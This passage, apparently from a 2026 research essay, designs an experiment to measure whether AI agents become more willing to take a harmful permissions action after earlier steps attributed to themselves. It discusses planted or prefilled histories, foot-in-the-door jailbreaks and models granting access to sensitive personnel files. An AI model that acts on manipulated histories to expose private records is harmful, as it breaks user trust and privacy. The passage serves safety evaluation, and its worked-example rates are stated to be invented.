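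With the smaller budget and all three judges required to agree, the foot-in-the-door method succeeded in 7.6% to 28.9% of cases. Even these rates don't isolate the effect of starting with small requests, because the smaller budget still allowed retries and Zhang and colleagues didn't test making the harmful request directly with the same number of attempts.

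## What would one experiment that separates these causes look like?

One experiment could separate most of these causes by giving an agent the same harmful request after four different histories, with and without a restatement of the rule. Two of the histories would contain the same harmless steps, attributed to the agent itself in one and to another agent in the other. The difference in compliance between those two would measure commitment pull.

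No published study seems to have combined such an attribution swap with a harmful action in a tool environment. Xiao and Yu changed who had done the earlier work in a tool environment, but their tasks involved no harmful actions. Khullar and colleagues swapped the attribution of harmful actions but measured ratings. Wu and colleagues measured harmful tool calls but never varied who had taken the earlier steps.

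### Four histories, two rule conditions and a twin

In the permissions task, every run would start from the same restored copy of the drive, with three accounts closed and the merged group in place. Every run would end with the same request, to give the merged group access to the folder of salary reviews and medical-leave letters. Just before that request comes a neutral summary of the drive's state. Before the summary, the agent sees one of four histories:

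- State summary only: no earlier steps.
- Padding: logs from an unrelated job, with as many tokens as the four steps.
- Another agent's steps: the four calls and their results, with a notice that another agent took them.
- The agent's own steps: the same calls and results, with a notice of equal length that the agent has been on the job from the start.

The summary appears in all four arms so that the medical letters get the same emphasis in each. A program should write it from the drive's actual state, because agents can get permissions wrong when they summarise their own work. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of such summaries contradicted the record on permissions or requirements. Stating the facts directly also seems safer than passing on a condensed account. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied safety requirements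 that an agent must meet before acting. Every requirement survived when the next agent received the state directly, but 97.2% lost their force after repeated compression.

The notice should describe the other agent as a separate copy of the same model with the same permissions, so that the agent has no reason to treat the earlier steps as a superior's approval or to trust them less than its own. The calls should stay in the same turns and format in both arms, so that only the notice differs. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of agents under pressure from a majority, made a similarly narrow change by editing only the text of the agent's earlier turn to hide its first answer. With the answer hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions, up from 8%, while a Llama model gave in less often. Removing the earlier answer also changed the turn structure and the wording, so the study doesn't treat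 that comparison as a clean test of commitment.

Half of the runs restate the rule about personnel records between the summary and the request, using the same words each time. Everything else stays fixed. The paired runs in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) provide a useful checklist of what to hold fixed, including the random seed, temperature, token limit, tool descriptions and scoring program.

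Each of these eight combinations has a benign twin, in which the folder holds meeting-room bookings, so there are 16 cells. The twins would check for practice with the tool and also show whether restating the rule makes the agent refuse harmless requests.

Finally, the agent needs a safe way to make progress, such as giving access only to the personnel department. Shang and colleagues classify each decision by whether a safe action could still fulfil the request. Each scenario should have the same classification in all four histories. Otherwise, refusing will mean giving up more progress on the request in some histories than in others.

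### A worked example

The harmful-action rates below are invented.

| Rule before the decision | State summary only | Padding | Another agent's steps | The agent's own steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not restated | 10% | 14% | 22% | 30% |
| Restated | 8% | 9% | 15% | 24% |

Harm is 20 percentage points higher with the agent's own steps than with the state summary when the restatement is absent, and 16 points higher when it is present. Each increase divides into three parts.

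| Comparison | Not restated (points) | Restated (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Padding minus state summary | 4 | 1 |
| Another agent's steps minus padding | 8 | 6 |
| Own steps minus another agent's | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

The first row shows the effect of length. The second shows the combined effect of everything the steps add regardless of who took them, such as a visible pattern of granted access and any details the summary leaves out. The third shows commitment pull, which is 8 or 9 points. In this example, the agent's own authorship of the steps accounts for less than half of the raw rise when the rule isn't restated and more than half when it is.

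Restating the rule removes 4 of the 20 points: it cuts the effect of length by 3 and the effect of the steps' content by 2, but raises commitment pull by 1. Most of the apparent effect of length was therefore due to instruction dilution. The 4 points aren't a separate share for dilution, because length, the steps' content and commitment pull already account for all 20.

The amount credited to each cause can also depend on the order of the comparisons. The rate falls by 22 points from the most harmful cell (30%) to the least harmful (8%). If the experimenter restates the rule first and then removes the history, the restatement accounts for 6 points and the removal for 16. In the opposite order, the removal accounts for 20 points and the restatement for 2. Both calculations are correct, so the report should give all eight rates, not just each cause's share.

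An interaction means that the effect of one change depends on another. Here the interaction between authorship and the restatement is

$$(30-22)-(24-15)=-1 \text{ point},$$

which is close to none. Suppose instead that restating the rule brought the last two rates to 15% and 15%. Commitment pull would then be 8 points when the rule was far back in the context and zero when it was recent. The agent's own steps would matter only once the rule had lost influence, and a reminder would be enough to fix the problem. If the gap stayed at 8 or 9 points, as in the table, a reminder would make the agent safer overall but leave the pull intact.

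Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. In percentage points, commitment pull is nearly the same in both rows. As an odds ratio, it is about 1.5 without the restatement and 1.8 with it, because a change of 9 points is proportionally larger when the starting rate is lower. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

### How many scenarios it would take

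The McNemar test uses only the induced and suppressed pairs, together called discordant pairs. If $q$ is the share of discordant pairs and $\delta$ is the true difference between the arms, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$N=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 8 points with 20% of pairs discordant,

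$$N=\frac{(1.96\times0.447+0.84\times0.440)^2}{0.0064}\approx 243.$$

Of those 243 pairs, about 34 would be induced and 15 suppressed. The exact version of the test needs slightly more pairs. With 243 pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 2.5 to 13.5 points, so the experiment could show that commitment pull exists but could not measure its size precisely.

RogueHandoff-20 has only 20 scenarios, so if 20% of pairs were discordant, there would be about four. Even if all four were induced, $p$ would be 0.125, so a benchmark of that size would almost certainly miss an 8-point effect with one run per arm.

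Other questions that the same design raises need more scenarios.

| What the experiment should establish | Scenarios needed (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Commitment pull of 8 points, 20% of pairs discordant | 243 |
| The same, 39% of pairs discordant | 474 |
| A length effect of 4 points, 20% discordant | 980 |
| Commitment pull that changes by 8 points when the rule is restated | 480 |
| Commitment pull within 5 points of zero, when there is really none | 685 |

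The second row covers the case where the two runs in a pair are no more alike than runs from different scenarios. At rates of 22% and 30%, 39% of pairs would then disagree by chance. The share of discordant pairs is hard to guess, so a small pilot should estimate it before anyone sets the size of the experiment.

The 1-point interaction in the worked example would take about 30,000 scenarios to detect, so in practice nobody could distinguish it from zero. But the design measures commitment pull twice, with and without the rule restated. Averaging the two estimates could reduce the number of scenarios needed to measure that pull to between 105 and 210, depending on how closely the estimates agree within scenarios.

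A null result needs its own test, because a small experiment can fail to detect a real difference. Xiao and Yu decided in advance to call two conditions equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The effect of crediting the work to somebody else met this standard in eight of ten models. In Qwen3-Next, the effect was not statistically detectable but didn't meet the standard either, so the question remains open for that model.

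With one run per cell, 243 scenarios would take 3,888 runs for each model. The primary test should compare the agent's own steps with another agent's, and it should be named before the runs begin. If three comparisons were treated as equally important, the strictest threshold in a standard correction for multiple tests would be 0.0167 instead of 0.05, and detecting the same 8-point difference could require about 325 pairs.

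### RogueHandoff's proposed ablation

Wu and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an ablation of harmful histories, which would remove parts of a history to find out which ones matter. Their resumed histories combine the observations from the two inspections, the earlier agent's plan, and the pending harmful call. Including or leaving out each of these three components gives $2^3=8$ histories. The current message is "Continue" in all of them.

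They also propose a placebo, a harmless pending call with the same syntax as the harmful one. In the permissions task, it might give the merged group access to another folder of finished reports. If the agent then opened the medical letters as often as it did after a harmful pending call, the presence of a complete call would matter more than what the call does. If harm rose only with the harmful call, the agent would be adopting that particular action.

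In a further test, the user's current message would explicitly tell the agent not to take the action. An agent that treats the earlier plan as approved should stop, because the user has withdrawn that approval, while one that simply takes the next step in a sequence might carry on. This test would also rule out the explanation that the agent was obeying "Continue" as an order to finish the harmful work.

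The eight cells could also help separate the other proposed mechanisms. If accurate observations make a bad action look justified, they should raise harm mainly when a plan or a pending call accompanies them. If a complete call has an effect of its own, adding it should raise harm more than adding the same intention in prose. Wu and colleagues would repeat the cells with the call in its native format and written out as text, since the native format may also have an effect. Agent software can interfere with tests that leave a call unanswered. Theirs would normally have inserted a failed result after the call, so they had to switch that off.

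Removing components can also produce histories that would never occur naturally, such as a call whose exact arguments the agent had no way of knowing. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) therefore resamples an action, forces a different action or observation, or alters the context or the policy instead of removing steps. The ablation could replace the real inspection with an inspection of an unrelated record.

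This experiment would explain how agents take up harm that is already under way, but not how they become committed after harmless steps. None of its eight cells changes who took the earlier steps. Adding the attribution swap would double the cells to sixteen and show whether a plan or pending call influences an agent more when it is the agent's own than when it is someone else's.

### When the agent doubts the history

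The comparison works only if the agent believes that it took the steps attributed to it and that it did not take the steps attributed to the other agent.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' own turns and measured detection (the model, when asked, says the text isn't its own) and resistance (it returns to its usual answer instead of following the inserted text). Models often showed one without the other. When a fabricated earlier reply stated a preference that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't hold, the model returned to its usual preference without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases, and detected the insertion but followed it anyway in 4%. Asking a model whether it wrote the history therefore isn't enough to show whether the history influenced it.

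Doubts can be much more common in agent runs that contain misconduct. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of planted histories of harmful actions when asked about them. The AISI sabotage study found low awareness in other Claude models, so this varies. The 88% is also hard to interpret because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had no comparable misconduct that the model had really produced, and it might have disowned that too. Opus 4.6, for example, disowned most of its own successful coding runs. Harmless steps should raise fewer doubts, since all eight models in the preference tests resisted inserted text less when it agreed with their usual preferences.

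Some of the cues are trivial. Evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the messages. Writing style also affected detection. The best remedy is to record the four harmless steps from the tested model itself and replay them with identical formatting.

Using the model's own text matters even if the model never expresses doubt in it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they read different texts. In a test of five models, each was most certain when reading its own responses. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B was also more certain when the text was in the assistant's turn than in the user's. If the experiment's two arms used text from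 different models, or placed it in different turns, they would differ in more than the stated author.

Recorded steps create the opposite problem in the other arm, where the agent reads its own writing under a label that credits another agent. Describing the other agent as a copy of the same model makes the label plausible, but could weaken the contrast if the model treats a copy's work much like its own. In some scenarios, the experimenter could use steps from the tested model and from a different model, and present each set under both labels. This would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

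The authorship label may be too weak, since turn position mattered more than stated authorship in the ratings that Khullar and colleagues collected. The main design puts both sets of steps in the agent's turns, so any effect of turn position would appear in both arms and cancel out. Two extra arms can check for this by showing the steps as a log in the user's message, labeled as the agent's own in one arm and as another agent's in the other. If harm falls when the steps move to the log, whichever label they carry, the main comparison has probably understated the pull, although the change of format could also explain part of the drop.

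Experimenters can test whether the agent accepted the label by asking it, in separate copies of the runs, who took the earlier steps. The question should never appear in the runs that measure harm. In another test by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, models asked only to continue almost never mentioned a replaced turn, and warning models about possible insertions made them disown genuine text more often too.

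### When earlier steps change the right answer

It can be reasonable for the agent to decide differently at step five than it would have at the start. If closing the old accounts has left a team without access to something it needs, the agent has a new reason to finish. To prevent this, the drive should be usable after step four, and stopping there should leave nobody worse off.

Changing which agent took the earlier steps can also change who is responsible for checking. Sun and colleagues report that a kind of handoff they call ownership deferral deactivated a safety requirement 76.7% of the time. An agent that inherits a task may assume that someone else is responsible for the rule about personnel records. Harm would then rise after another agent's steps for a reason unrelated to commitment, and the comparison would underestimate commitment pull. Both notices should therefore say that the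 current agent is responsible for checking every remaining action.

Reviewers can also read each history and judge whether the action would be acceptable. Before looking at what the agents did, the experimenter should drop any scenario in which the reviewers' judgment depends on which history they read.

### Floors, ceilings and errors in scoring

If a model nearly always refuses or nearly always complies, the history can make little difference. The modified Qwen model in RogueHandoff nearly always complied, while six of the 17 models in *History Anchors* never chose an unsafe action under the neutral prompt.

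In the worked example, commitment pull multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.5. The same multiplier would raise a 2% rate to only about 3%, and detecting that 1-point difference could take about 3,800 pairs. Finding no harm in a small sample also doesn't show that the true rate is near zero. As Wu and colleagues note for their normal tasks, no harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%, even if the scenarios are all alike.

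The remedy is to pilot the scenarios on each model and keep those with intermediate rates. The pilot runs must not count as results, because some scenarios will pass the pilot by luck and later return to their usual rates. If the experimenter reused the pilot as the fresh arm, that change could look like an effect of history.

Scoring should depend on the state of the drive wherever possible. For example, a program can check whether the merged group has access to the folder. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses such checks when it can, and otherwise gives a judge model the record without the experimental labels. Removing the labels would not be enough in this experiment because the history would still reveal the condition, so a judge model should see only the final request, the facts about the folder, and what the agent did next.

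When the judge has the same error rates in both arms, the measured difference shrinks. If it misses 20% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a true gap of 8 points becomes 6. The judge can also create a gap if its error rates differ between arms. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs only after the agent's own steps, that arm's 30% rate rises by 3.5 points.

Xiao and Yu tested their judges on 330 answers with known grades and used judges from a different model family than the agent's. An audit still found that some judges had read only the first 2,000 characters of an answer. Regrading the 342 affected records in the main dataset changed 35 grades.

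The experiment also needs a precise rule for scoring runs in which the agent changes its mind. Jaipersaud and Creager saw their model sometimes attempt the harmful call early in a run and later refuse. A score based on the agent's last message would count such a run as safe, even if the folder had been open for several steps.

### More than one run per cell

Running each scenario several times per cell gives it a rate, so the experimenter can see whether an average rise of 8 points comes from a small change in most scenarios or a large change in a few. Jaipersaud and Creager ran each conflict in a given environment twenty times, ten with the mail tools listed first and ten with the action tools first. They therefore also averaged over tool order, an arbitrary choice that could have affected the result.

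How much the repeats help depends on what causes the disagreement within pairs. If every scenario had the same underlying rates of 22% and 30%, five runs per cell would cut the required number of scenarios from about 470 to 94, with the same total number of runs. If each scenario always gave the same result, repeats would add nothing. A pilot that ran 30 scenarios five times in each of the two arms that differ only in authorship, for 300 runs in total, would roughly show which case is closer.
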